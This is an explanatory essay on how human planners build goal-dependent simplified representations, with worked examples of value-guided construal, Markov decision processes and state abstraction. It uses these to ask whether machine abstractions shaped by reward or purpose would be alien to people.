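# Goal-dependent simplified representations in human planning, and what they imply about machine abstractions

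## Goals, simplified representations and the question about machines

People who plan a journey or sort their belongings attend to only part of the situation, and which part depends on their goal. Psychologists study this selectivity through experiments on planning, attention and categories. It also interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), because programs that learn to act often compress what they observe, and anyone who wants to understand such a program needs to know whether a person could make sense of the compressed version.

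Maps are a familiar example of simplified representations that depend on a goal. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) compare a satellite photograph of Princeton, New Jersey, with two maps of the town, one for cycling and one for driving. Both maps omit the trees and parked cars in the photograph. They also differ from each other, since a path closed to cars is useful to a cyclist but not to a driver. More detail would not improve either map. Ho and colleagues recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers try to map every detail of a country and produce a map as large as the country, which nobody can use.

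Categories can depend on a goal in much the same way. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) uses the term "ad hoc category" for a category that people put together on the spot to serve a goal. He gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, such as children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. The dog has far more in common with other mammals, but most of them don't belong on the list. The entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that a robin, a pigeon and a hawk look like a group whatever the situation, because they share wings, feathers and beaks. Children, pets and heirlooms look like a group only when the house is burning and all that matters about them is that they are precious.

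### Representation, abstraction, reward and purpose

A representation is whatever a person or machine holds internally about a situation and uses to predict or act. The two maps are paper stand-ins for such internal representations. An abstraction is a representation that leaves out or merges details of what it represents. For example, a driver who forgets about the footpaths leaves out a detail, while a householder who treats the dog and the blanket alike, as things to carry to the door, merges two things she could easily tell apart.

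A goal is an outcome that someone wants to reach in a particular task, such as getting to the library. Reward, also called utility in research on planning, is the number that a decision model assigns to an outcome, and planning maximises the sum of these numbers. The simplest way to link the two is to give a program a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this link in a book-length survey of the branch of AI in which programs learn how to act from the rewards they receive.

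A purpose is wider than a goal, because it is what a person or system is trying to bring about across its tasks. A nurse who wants her patients to recover might read a chart, fetch a drug and telephone a relative in the same half hour. Each task has its own goal, and a modeller could write a separate reward function for each, but her purpose stays the same.

Many researchers in reinforcement learning work as if a single reward function could also express the purpose. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this idea as what is now called the reward hypothesis, on which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues work out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan summarise the result in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*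 (2024). If a purpose amounts to a set of preferences over outcomes, a reward function can capture it exactly if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, four of them from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

The axioms exclude some purposes that people plausibly have. The first, completeness, requires that every pair of outcomes can be compared, and some people will deny that happiness can be compared with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Another axiom excludes certain attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues conclude that reward is one language for describing goals, and that its users should know its limits. It is therefore safer not to use "reward function" and "purpose" interchangeably.

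### The decision model

Most formal work on planning uses a model called the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the decision needs. *Actions* are what the planner can do in that state. *Transitions* give the probability of each state that might come next, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Reward* is a number assigned to what happens. A *plan*, which Murphy calls a policy, specifies an action for every state. The *value* of a plan from a given state is the total reward the planner can expect if she follows it from there.

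Take a cyclist on her way to the library. The main road takes 16 minutes. The towpath takes 10, but seven minutes along it there is a gate, which is shut one day in five. If she finds it shut, she has to ride back and go round by the road, which takes another 23 minutes. Suppose that every minute costs her one unit of reward. The value of the road plan is then −16. The value of the towpath plan comes from working backwards with the rule

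V(s) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The value of a state is the reward for the action the plan picks there, plus the value of each possible next state weighted by its probability. An open gate is worth −3, because three minutes of riding remain, and a shut gate is worth −23. From home, the towpath plan is therefore worth −7 + 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−23) = −14, so she should take the towpath.

Now suppose only the reward changes. The library closes in 20 minutes, and she gets 1 for arriving before then and 0 otherwise. The road always gets her there in time, so its value is 1. The towpath fails whenever the gate is shut, so its value is 0.8. The road is now the better plan, even though the streets and the gate haven't changed. The state now also has to include the minutes already gone, which she could ignore under the first reward because each minute lowered it by the same amount whenever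 she spent it.

The model also shows that the comparison of the two maps is imprecise. A cyclist and a driver going to the same library may have exactly the same goal and reward, but their actions and transitions differ because the driver cannot take the towpath. When psychologists write that a representation depends on a person's goal, they sometimes mean the whole task, including the available means. An experiment in which a new task produces a new representation does not by itself isolate the effect of the reward.

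A planner who knows the transitions and rewards of a small task can calculate the best plan, as above. But programs usually start without knowing how their surroundings will respond, so they have to learn a good plan from experience.

### Searching a representation, and choosing one

For a long time the standard account of planning took the representation for granted. The account goes back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote computer programs that solved puzzles and compared them, step by step, with people who thought aloud. *Human Problem Solving*, their summary of the theory as it stood in 1970, separates the task environment, the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, the problem as a particular person represents it. The solver starts at one point in the problem space, applies an operator (a permitted step, such as a chess move) to reach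 another, and continues until she reaches a solution.

Most problem spaces are far too big to search completely. One of Simon and Newell's puzzles asks for digits to replace the letters in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT so that the sum is correct, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Simon and Newell estimated that someone who tried five a minute would need about a month, but many people finish in ten minutes by using heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the search to promising places. Here the rule is to work on the column the solver already knows most about. Since 5 + 5 ends in 0, T must be 0, with 1 to carry. Continuing in this way settles six letters without guessing and leaves only N, B and O to share the digits 6, 3 and 2.

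On this account, planning well means searching well. According to Ho and colleagues, much of the later work also focused on search. Psychologists and computer scientists studied how a planner can look fewer moves ahead or abandon weak sequences of moves early, and they assumed that the planner's representation of the problem stays fixed.

Simon and Newell knew what this left out. They describe a tennis tournament with 109 entrants in which the loser of each match drops out, and they ask how to pair the players so as to need the fewest matches. Searching through all the possible draws is hopeless, but a person who thinks about the losers doesn't need to search. Each match removes one player and 108 players have to go, so every draw takes 108 matches. Simon and Newell claimed only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to the question of how people arrive at a problem space when they meet a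 new task. But they also rejected the idea that the real work is over once a person has a problem space, because people who have solved one chess problem still find the next one hard. The label "fixed representation" arguably fits the research that followed them better than it fits their own view.

Ho and colleagues take up the question that Simon and Newell left open. They propose that people choose a simplified version of the task as part of planning. In what they call value-guided construal, the planner weighs how well she would act on the simplified version against how much she would have to keep in mind. She therefore decides both what to represent and what to do. An article for general readers with the same title as the study, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, gives a quick test for mazes, in which an obstacle belongs in the representation if removing it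 would change the best route.

The towpath gate shows how the answer can depend on the reward. When the goal is to minimize travel time, a cyclist doesn't need to remember the gate. If she forgets it, she thinks the towpath plan is worth −10 instead of its true value, −14, but she still picks the better route. When the library is about to close, she does need to remember it. If she forgets, both routes seem to get her there in time, so she has no reason to prefer the road, and if she takes the towpath she will arrive too late one day in five.

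If people do choose their representations, a plan can fail even when the planner searches well, because the planner's version of the task can leave out something important. Two competent people with different aims may also look at the same street and remember different things about it.

### What "alien" would mean

Concern about machine concepts in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, dates back to at least 2019. That year, Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* described the views of Chris Olah, who studies what neural networks learn internally. Olah had found that better networks tend to have clearer concepts. For example, he could interpret the image classifier InceptionV1 more easily than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human level, after which networks would move on to "still crisp but now quite alien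 concepts". The trend toward clearer concepts rests on networks he had examined, but the later shift to alien ones was a conjecture about networks that did not yet exist.

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives reasons to expect that machines may form concepts unlike ours. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way owes a good deal to our needs and brains. A machine might find abstractions that do a job better than ours, or the underlying structure of the world might be very unlike our everyday picture of it. Del Rivo thinks alien concepts are unlikely for dogs and tables but very likely for physics and mathematics. The essay also considers concepts that people invent for a particular activity, such as the pawn in chess. The concept of a pawn is useful only because of the game, so nobody would arrive at it by looking at a piece of wood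 before the game existed.

Research on human planning and categories bears on one version of this worry, which is that people could not understand a machine's abstractions simply because they depend on its reward. A machine that learns from reward may keep only what matters to that reward. Murphy describes programs that compress each observation, such as an image, into a much smaller set of numbers, which can encourage the programs to focus on the relevant parts. People seem to do something similar. The cyclist keeps the gate in mind or drops it depending on the purpose of her ride, and anyone who knows her errand can see why. If a machine's abstraction is alien to people, the reason could be its dependence on reward, a purpose that people do not have, or something else, such as the machine's senses or the size of its memory.

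Answering the question requires a testable definition of "alien". A practical working definition is that an abstraction is alien, rather than just unfamiliar, if capable people cannot learn to use it even when they know its purpose and have seen examples. Using it means sorting new cases with it or predicting what a machine that relies on it will do, not just repeating a description of it. Del Rivo speaks of thinking that is "incommensurable with our ordinary ways of thinking", which is harder to test.

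Much of what seems strange is merely unfamiliar by this standard. A pawn means nothing to someone who has never seen chess, but an afternoon's teaching can change that. Someone who hears the list "children, dog, stereo, blanket" may not know what connects the items, but could extend the list after hearing "house fire". Even exotic physics, which Del Rivo considers one of the most likely places to find alien concepts, would be merely unfamiliar if physicists could master it with good lessons.

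The definition leaves open who counts as capable and how much teaching makes a fair trial. An abstraction that takes a specialist ten years to learn counts as unfamiliar, not alien, but it is no more use than an alien one to someone who has to check a machine's decision this afternoon.

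## A formal model of choosing what to represent

The cyclist could forget the towpath gate when she only wanted a quick ride, but not when the library was about to close. Ho and colleagues turn this kind of judgement into a calculation with value-guided construal, a model that gives a numerical score to every simplified version of a task, called a construal.

### Elements and construals

The model begins with a Markov decision process and breaks its transitions into separate cause-effect relationships, or elements. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with a living room, where one element is that someone who walks into the couch hits it, and another is that someone who pulls on the coffee table moves it. A person who thinks only about the table may plan to drag it across the room without foreseeing that she will back into the couch.

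An element is a function φᵢ(s′ | s, a), which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome s′ of taking action a in state s. A construal, c, is a subset of the elements. Three elements give eight possible construals, including the empty set and the full set, and each additional element doubles the number.

The planner needs a single set of transitions to plan with. She gets it by multiplying together the elements in her construal:

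P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over the elements φᵢ in c

The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this way of combining distributions a product of experts. Any one element can rule out an outcome by assigning it 0, whatever the others assign.

In the mazes that Ho and colleagues built to test the model, each obstacle is an element that stops anyone who tries to enter it. Another element covers ordinary movement. When the planner presses an arrow key, she moves one square with probability 0.99999 and otherwise stays put. Every construal includes movement and the maze's central walls, so she chooses only which obstacles to include.

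Suppose an obstacle's element assigns 0 to ending up inside the obstacle and 1 to anything else. If she presses the key that would take her into it, the product for moving is 0.99999 × 0 = 0, and the product for staying is 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001. After rescaling, the probability of staying is 1, so the obstacle blocks her. If the movement element assigned 0 to staying, both products would be 0 and could not be rescaled into probabilities. If she leaves the obstacle out, only the movement element applies, and she walks straight through the obstacle in her version of the maze.

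### Scoring a construal

From her construal the planner computes π_c, the plan that would be best if the construal were accurate. She then has to carry out this plan in the real task, where the things she left out still have their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore score the plan by what it earns there:

U(π_c) = U(s₀) + Σ π_c(a | s₀) Σ P(s′ | s₀, a) × V(s′)

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. U(s₀) is the reward in the starting state, π_c(a | s₀) is the probability of taking action a there under the plan, and V(s′) is the value of following the same plan from s′ onwards. P has no subscript because the plan is evaluated on the real transitions, even though it was computed from the simplified ones. In the living room, the person who forgot the couch expects to move the table without trouble, but her plan's score includes the stumble.

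The value of representation subtracts a cost from this utility:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here |c| is the number of elements in the construal, so each one costs a single unit of reward.

The cost term places the model within resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out in *Resource-rational analysis* and which treats human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. A researcher states what a person is trying to achieve and how much effort thinking takes, then works out the best that person could do. Icard and Goodman had already applied this idea to causal knowledge in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (2015). They asked how the mind disregards causal knowledge that seems irrelevant, and proposed that a good submodel of what a person knows balances accurate prediction against the computation it requires. Ho and colleagues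 replace accurate prediction with the usefulness of the plan, so a construal can predict badly and still score well if its errors don't spoil the plan.

Counting elements is a crude measure of mental effort. Ho and colleagues justify it as a rough stand-in for the length of a computer program that describes the simplified transitions, and they note that a modeller could also include the effort of a particular planning method or a hard limit on capacity. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, discusses other measures, including some from information theory, and expects a good deal of abstraction in any resource-rational strategy, however effort is measured. If he is right, the general claim that limited planners leave things out holds under other measures, but the model's predictions about particular obstacles may change.

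Ho and colleagues don't assume that the planner always finds the construal with the highest score. She chooses among construals with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

This is the softmax rule, and α is its temperature. When α is close to 0, she almost always picks the best construal, and when α is large, she picks almost at random. Ho and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the predictions they registered before collecting data.

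Finally, adding up P(c) over all the construals that include a given obstacle gives the probability that the planner represents that obstacle. Experimenters can't observe a construal directly, but they can ask people how aware they were of each obstacle and compare the answers with these probabilities, as Ho and colleagues did in their maze studies.

### An example with three obstacles

A planner stands in the middle of a grid with three obstacles, A, B and C, each a wall three squares long. Her goal is six squares due east. A lies squarely across the straight path to the goal, so she has to move two squares sideways to get around it and two squares back, which makes the trip 10 steps instead of six. B lies across the path due north in the same way. C is to the southwest and blocks neither path.

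She incurs a penalty of 1 for each step until she reaches the goal. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step's penalty counts for 1% less than the one before. The total penalty for ten steps is therefore 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.56.

If she represents nothing, she expects to walk straight to the goal in six steps, for a discounted reward of −5.85. In the real grid, she reaches A and keeps pressing the key for east. She loses 1 at every step forever, so her discounted total is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. If she represents A, she plans the detour and gets −9.56, minus 1 for keeping A in mind, for a score of −10.56. Adding B doesn't change her route, so it only lowers the score by 1, to −11.56.

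The table gives the scores of all eight construals for this goal and for a second goal, six squares due north, where B is in the way instead of A.

| Elements in the construal | Score, goal to the east | Score, goal to the north |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 |
| A | −10.56 | −101 |
| B | −101 | −10.56 |
| C | −101 | −101 |
| A and B | −11.56 | −11.56 |
| A and C | −11.56 | −102 |
| B and C | −102 | −11.56 |
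| A, B and C | −12.56 | −12.56 |

The temperature controls how many useless details a planner represents. For the goal to the east, the construal with A alone scores 1 higher than the one with A and B. At a temperature of 0.1, this makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, and the probability that the planner represents B is about 0.00005. At a temperature of 1, that probability rises to about 0.27. She is practically certain to represent A at either temperature.

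When the goal moves to the north, A and B swap roles. The walls, the starting square and the effects of the arrow keys stay the same. Only the square where the trip and its costs end has changed. If the goal were six squares due south, with nothing in the way, the best construal would be the empty one, with a score of −5.85.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give an everyday case with the same structure. A driver wants to overtake a car on the highway while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. She may crash into the second car if she ignores it, but attending to the parked car as well gives her more to keep in mind without changing how she drives. The best construal therefore includes the two moving cars and leaves out the parked one.

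### Revising the construal during planning

So far the planner has chosen one construal at the start and kept it. This is why she can stay stuck at A forever, which no real person would do. It also means that each obstacle is either in the construal for the whole trip or left out entirely, although some obstacles matter for only a few moves and others for most of the trip.

Ho and colleagues therefore added a version in which the planner can revise her construal at every step. Her situation now consists of the state s and the construal c that she is holding. She chooses a next construal, c′, and the value of her situation is

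V(s, c) = U(s) + max [ Σ P(s′ | s, c′) × V(s′, c′) − |c′ − c| ]

The maximum is over all the construals she could switch to. P(s′ | s, c′) is the probability that she reaches s′ in the real task if she takes her next step from the plan for c′. The penalty |c′ − c| counts only the elements of c′ that were not in c, so she is penalized once for bringing an obstacle to mind, but not for keeping or dropping it. The penalty gives her a reason to be consistent, because without it she could switch freely to a completely different construal at every square.

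Suppose her route takes her round A and later round B. Under the first version, she has to represent both before she starts, whereas under the second she can begin with A and add B later. Once she is past A, she has no reason under the formula to keep representing it. The prediction for each obstacle becomes the expected share of the process during which her construal includes it. An obstacle that affects only the first few moves can score lower than one that affects decisions across much of the maze.

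### Coarse models and false ones

The construed task has the same states, actions and reward as the real one and differs only in its transitions. A planner who leaves out A still represents every square of the grid, including the three that A covers, but she is wrong about what happens when she tries to enter them.

As Icard explains, philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which omits details, from idealisation, which misrepresents the facts. He illustrates abstraction with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger ring on a smaller one. With four rings and three pegs, there are 81 legal arrangements. A solver can avoid thinking about most of them by treating "move the top three rings to the spare peg" as a single action. She then moves the largest ring and puts the other three back on top of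 it. Her plan omits the individual moves within each three-ring action, but nothing in it is false.

Icard says that the transitions in the model of Ho and colleagues mix abstraction with idealisation. The transitions are inaccurate because the planner builds them from causal knowledge with details missing. In the grid, the list "A" is an abstraction of the list "A, B, C", but the transitions that follow from the shorter list give a probability of 0.99999 of walking into B, when the true probability is 0. State abstraction in reinforcement learning might instead merge several squares into one region, which would lose detail without having to introduce a falsehood of this kind.

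When the goal is to the east, the falsehood about B is harmless because her route never takes her there. If she kept the same construal when the goal moved north, she would walk into B and get stuck. An observer who learned her construal from the first trip and took it for a sparse but reliable description of the grid would make the same mistake. To use someone else's construal safely, a person needs to know what task it was for as well as what it contains.

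In a later form of the model, Banerjee and colleagues, including Ho, simplify more than the transitions by removing whole objects from the description of the state. In their simple driving task, hitting a traffic cone carries a penalty of 10 and hitting a parked car a penalty of 100. A driver who leaves a cone out of her construal also leaves out the penalty for hitting it, so her version of the reward changes too. The researchers consider the two forms roughly equivalent, and the forms differ little in the mazes, where obstacles carry no penalty. In both forms, the final score depends on the reward in the real task.

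### An ideal standard and the cost of meeting it

To get predictions for a maze, Ho and colleagues had a computer go through every subset of its obstacles. For each subset, it computed the best plan, evaluated that plan in the real maze and subtracted a penalty for each obstacle included. Most of the mazes had seven obstacles, which gives 128 possible subsets, or construals. The procedure sets a standard of optimality by specifying what an ideal planner would represent if her only limitation were the penalty for each element. Researchers can then ask how close people come to that standard. Ho and colleagues warn against reading the procedure as a description of what happens in people's heads, and they leave open how people find good construals.

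Such a standard is useful even if people systematically fall short of it. Banerjee and colleagues add a term to the score for habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may attend to ice by default, while a driver from southern California may tend to ignore it. In their simulations, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one icy patch and avoids another, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

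The standard is less plausible as an account of how people think once we count the computation needed to meet it. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a paradox. A construal is meant to spare the planner from thinking about everything, but to score one exactly, she has to know how its plan would turn out in the full task. Finding the best construal therefore takes more computation than including every object from the start.

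In the grid example, to learn that representing A alone earns −9.56, the planner has to check the detour against the real grid, which includes B and C. If she can do that, she could have just made one plan with all three walls. Instead, she makes and checks eight plans, and with 20 objects she would have 1,048,576 construals to score. The version with revisions needs even more computation because it combines every square with every construal. A maze of 11 by 11 squares with seven obstacles has up to 121 × 128 = 15,488 combinations. When Ho and colleagues fitted this version to people's responses, they considered only construals of three obstacles to save time.

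Chen and colleagues estimated how much this matters by running several planning methods on 40 randomly generated grids. They penalized each method for the computation it used and the objects it represented. Scoring construals in advance did best only when computation carried no penalty and the penalty for representing an object was small. When the penalty was high for computation and low for objects, planning with every object did best. In most other settings, the best method was their own just-in-time model, in which people add an object only when a mental simulation runs into it.

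This does not refute value-guided construal, because VOR(c) doesn't include the computation needed to find c. But it does mean that people whose representations come close to the optimum must find them with less computation. One possibility is that they reuse earlier work, as cyclists do when they follow a map whose maker has already chosen what to leave out. Banerjee and colleagues similarly trained one general driving program and hid objects from it, so that they didn't need to compute a new plan for every construal. In a scene with 15 vehicles, they also considered only the 15 construals that contain a single vehicle, out of 32,768 possible subsets. Chen and colleagues doubt that learning from past experience can fully explain how people find good construals, since estimates learned on familiar tasks don't easily carry over to new ones, and people cope with mazes they have never seen.

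### Where reward enters the formula

Reward affects the score of a construal twice. The planner maximises reward when she computes π_c, and the model then evaluates π_c by the reward it obtains in the real task. The penalty for including elements does not depend on reward. The best construal can change when only the reward changes, as it did when the goal moved north, so the representations in this model are reward-relative. Icard makes the same dependence explicit for resource rationality in general, where a way of proceeding is best relative to what counts as things going well and to the agent's limits.

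The size of the reward matters as well as its direction. In ordinary planning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best plan. Here it can change the best construal, because the penalty for each element stays at 1. If each step in the grid had a reward of −0.01 instead of −1, being stuck forever would give a total reward of −1. The empty construal would score −1 and the construal with A about −1.10, so the planner would do better to leave A out and stay stuck.

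The same thing happens to the cyclist. On the quick ride, she earns −14 whether or not she remembers the gate, so remembering it only subtracts 1 for mental effort. When the library is about to close and arriving in time is worth 1, remembering the gate gives her 1 − 1 = 0. If she forgets it, she may as well toss a coin between the two routes, which earns 0.9 on average, so by the formula she should forget the gate on this trip too. If arriving in time is worth 100, remembering scores 99 and forgetting scores 90, so her construal should include the gate. To predict what she will keep in mind, we have to know how much the library matters to her compared with a little mental effort, not just that she wants to get there. In the mazes, Ho and colleagues set this trade-off themselves, counting each remembered obstacle as one step. Icard points out that the utilities in such an analysis need not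 be the person's own, since a psychologist may stipulate them.

The formula scores a construal for one task, but a purpose usually covers many. Suppose the planner has to go east half the time and north half the time, and must use a single construal for both. A construal with only A would score −55.78 on average, while one with both A and B would score −11.56, only 1 worse than making a fresh construal for each trip. A planner with varied tasks and little opportunity to change its construal therefore does best with one that is less closely fitted to any single reward. The best construal would still leave out C, since neither trip goes near it.

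The reward does not determine the elements. Ho and colleagues decided in advance to count each obstacle as one element, a natural choice because people see a wall as a single thing. If each square of wall were a separate element, representing all of A would cost 3 instead of 1. The researchers suspect that the control of construals is deeply connected to how people come to represent objects and their parts, but their model takes the elements as given. Two planners with the same elements but different rewards will differ only in which items they keep from a common list, whereas planners who divide the world into different elements may have no common list, even if they have the same goal.

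## The argument that purpose, not reward-relativity, makes abstractions alien

When the planner on the grid simplified her task, she kept every square and left out walls. A program that learns from reward often simplifies differently, by treating several states of the world as one, which reinforcement learning researchers call state abstraction. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is. Without state abstraction, a program would have to relearn the value of each spot in the house for every place the car might be.

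### Merging states that are worth the same

Action values determine which states a program can safely merge. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q*(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the existing methods of merging states into one theory with five types. One of them, the Q*-abstraction, merges states whose optimal action values agree. If φ(s) is the group that contains state s, the rule is

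φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

Suppose a program moves along a corridor of three squares with a door at the right-hand end. It observes which square it is on and the colour of a lamp, which is either red or green and doesn't change during the trip. It can step left or right, but a step left from square 1, the leftmost, leaves it where it is. Going through the door ends the trip and earns a reward of 1, whatever the colour of the lamp. The discount factor is 0.9.

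Now only the reward changes. Going through the door still gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is green, but gives −1 when the lamp is red. The table shows the action values under the original "door reward" and the new "lamp reward".

| Square and lamp | Door reward: left, right | Lamp reward: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, green | 0.729, 0.81 | 0.729, 0.81 |
| 1, red | 0.729, 0.81 | 0, 0 |
| 2, green | 0.729, 0.9 | 0.729, 0.9 |
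| 2, red | 0.729, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| 3, green | 0.81, 1 | 0.81, 1 |
| 3, red | 0.81, 1 | 0, −1 |

Under the door reward, the red and green rows for each square match, so the program can merge six states into three and drop the colour. Under the lamp reward, it needs five groups. It has to keep the colour, but it can merge squares 1 and 2 when the lamp is red, because all that matters then is whether the next step right would take it through the door. An abstraction is reward-relative if its content depends on the reward it serves. This one is, because it changes with the reward even though the corridor, the lamp and the available steps stay the same.

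Merging by this rule doesn't worsen the program's plans, because the best plan for the merged task is also best in the original one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, extend the result to states whose action values differ by at most a small ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the program loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.001, that is 0.2 out of a possible total of 10. They also note that a program often has to solve the task before it can tell which states qualify for exact merging. Chen and colleagues found much the same difficulty with scoring construals.

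The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) describes a stricter rule than Q*-abstraction. This rule merges two states only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. For example, if one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 a step later, they have the same value at a discount factor of 0.9. A Q*-abstraction can merge them, but the stricter rule keeps them apart. The members of a group in a Q*-abstraction may therefore have nothing in common except their value to the program. Similarly, the things people would carry out of a burning house may have little in common except their value to those people.

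### The argument and where it comes from

This likeness suggests an argument about alien abstractions. It is a reconstruction, since no published work seems to state it in full:

1. The abstractions of a program that learns from reward can depend on that reward.
2. People's construals and ad hoc categories also depend on their goals.
3. People can understand one another's construals and ad hoc categories.
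4. Dependence on a goal or a reward is therefore not enough to make an abstraction alien.
5. If a machine's abstractions are alien to people, a difference in purpose is a more likely cause.

There is some direct evidence that people understand one another's construals. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed 100 participants the paths of simulated walkers through grids of blue blocks. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. A walker who overlooked the notches treated the whole block as solid, and might go to the goal she liked less because the one she preferred seemed walled in. Participants watched each walker cross three grids and then judged whether she knew about the notches and whether she preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

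In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, and she reached the pink goal in only one of three grids. Even so, 70% of participants inferred her preference correctly, and in the other three cases at least 98% did. A program that assumed every walker knew about the notches confidently inferred that the walker in the hardest case preferred yellow.

The instructions gave participants a good deal of help, though. They explained the notches, warned that some people overlook them, and said that everyone heads for their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. Participants had to choose between two construals they already knew about, not work out an unfamiliar one. The result is good evidence about people who share a stock of elements, but it isn't evidence of how they would manage without one.

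The closest published argument is probably Harwood's essay *Abstractions are not Natural*. Harwood imagines two systems playing a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, where each moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The systems have the same senses, the same surroundings and the same pressure to keep their programs short, but they score differently. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. System B gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the 4-by-4 square inside it. Harwood suspects that A would form abstractions for "top half" and "bottom half", while B would form abstractions for "outer rim" and "middle square".

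This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is plausible because a short program can't hold a separate instruction for every pixel. But Harwood asks whether systems form the same abstractions, not whether they could understand each other's. Anyone who reads the scoring rules can understand both pairs of abstractions in seconds, so the difference in purpose makes them different but not alien.

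Harwood argues against John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some ways of summarizing the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. A defender of the hypothesis replied that systems don't need similar aims or limits to converge if they are general and capable enough, although weaker systems may use different selections from the same set of abstractions. If that is right, purpose should matter less as machines improve, and alien abstractions should be rare.

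*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another essay, takes a position in between. On this view, learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures and surroundings, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast. Aliens who visited Earth would probably have arithmetic and some notion of a solid object, but they would need to study us to learn the concepts of a chair and a promise. This convergence can break down if the learner's architecture, training or objective changes, so purpose is only one of several conditions for sharing an abstraction.

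### How far the premises go

If the premises are true, dependence on a goal is not enough by itself to make an abstraction alien, but it could still contribute. Reward-relativity might be harmless in a creature with human senses and memory but cause trouble in a machine without them, just as a medicine can be harmless alone but dangerous with alcohol.

The inference that purpose makes abstractions alien is weaker still. Ruling out reward-relativity doesn't establish purpose as the explanation when several others remain, and the human cases don't show which is right. People who understand one another's construals have similar eyes, hands and memories, and have usually grown up among similar objects. Most of their purposes are also familiar to each other. A stranger can guess what belongs on a list of things to save from a house fire partly because she would want to save her own children.

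Purpose and reward-relativity aren't fully separate explanations, because a difference in purpose changes the abstraction through reward-relativity. In the corridor, the lamp reward brings the colour back only because the merging rule depends on action values, which depend on reward. Anyone who attributes the abstraction's alienness to purpose is therefore also attributing it to reward-relativity. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people who know the purpose behind a reward-relative abstraction still can't use it.

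Under the working definition of "alien", an abstraction that people can use once they know its purpose is merely unfamiliar. A difference in purpose alone can therefore make an abstraction alien only if people can't understand the machine's purpose well enough to reason with it. That may be true of some machines, but the argument then needs a much stronger claim than that machines and people have different purposes.

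Abstractions can also shape purposes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the world, which must have some representation of paperclips before it can have that goal. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values. If so, a machine might have a strange purpose because its abstractions are strange, rather than the reverse.

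An observer can easily confuse an odd representation with an odd purpose. In the earlier paper, Rane and colleagues describe someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is and might seem to want a bicycle to hit her. They also derive an upper bound on the error an observer can make by ignoring construals. The bound rises with the size of the rewards, the weight given to the future, and the gap between the real transitions and the ones the person has in mind. Someone baffled by a machine's behaviour may likewise attribute a bizarre purpose to it when its purpose is ordinary and only its representation is odd.

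### Ignoring the lamp and never having seen it

People who leave something out of a construal usually still have access to it. The cyclist who ignores the gate on a quick ride can recall it when the library is about to close, and a person in the corridor who has ignored the lamp can look at it again. But a program trained only with the door reward may never have learned to tell red from green.

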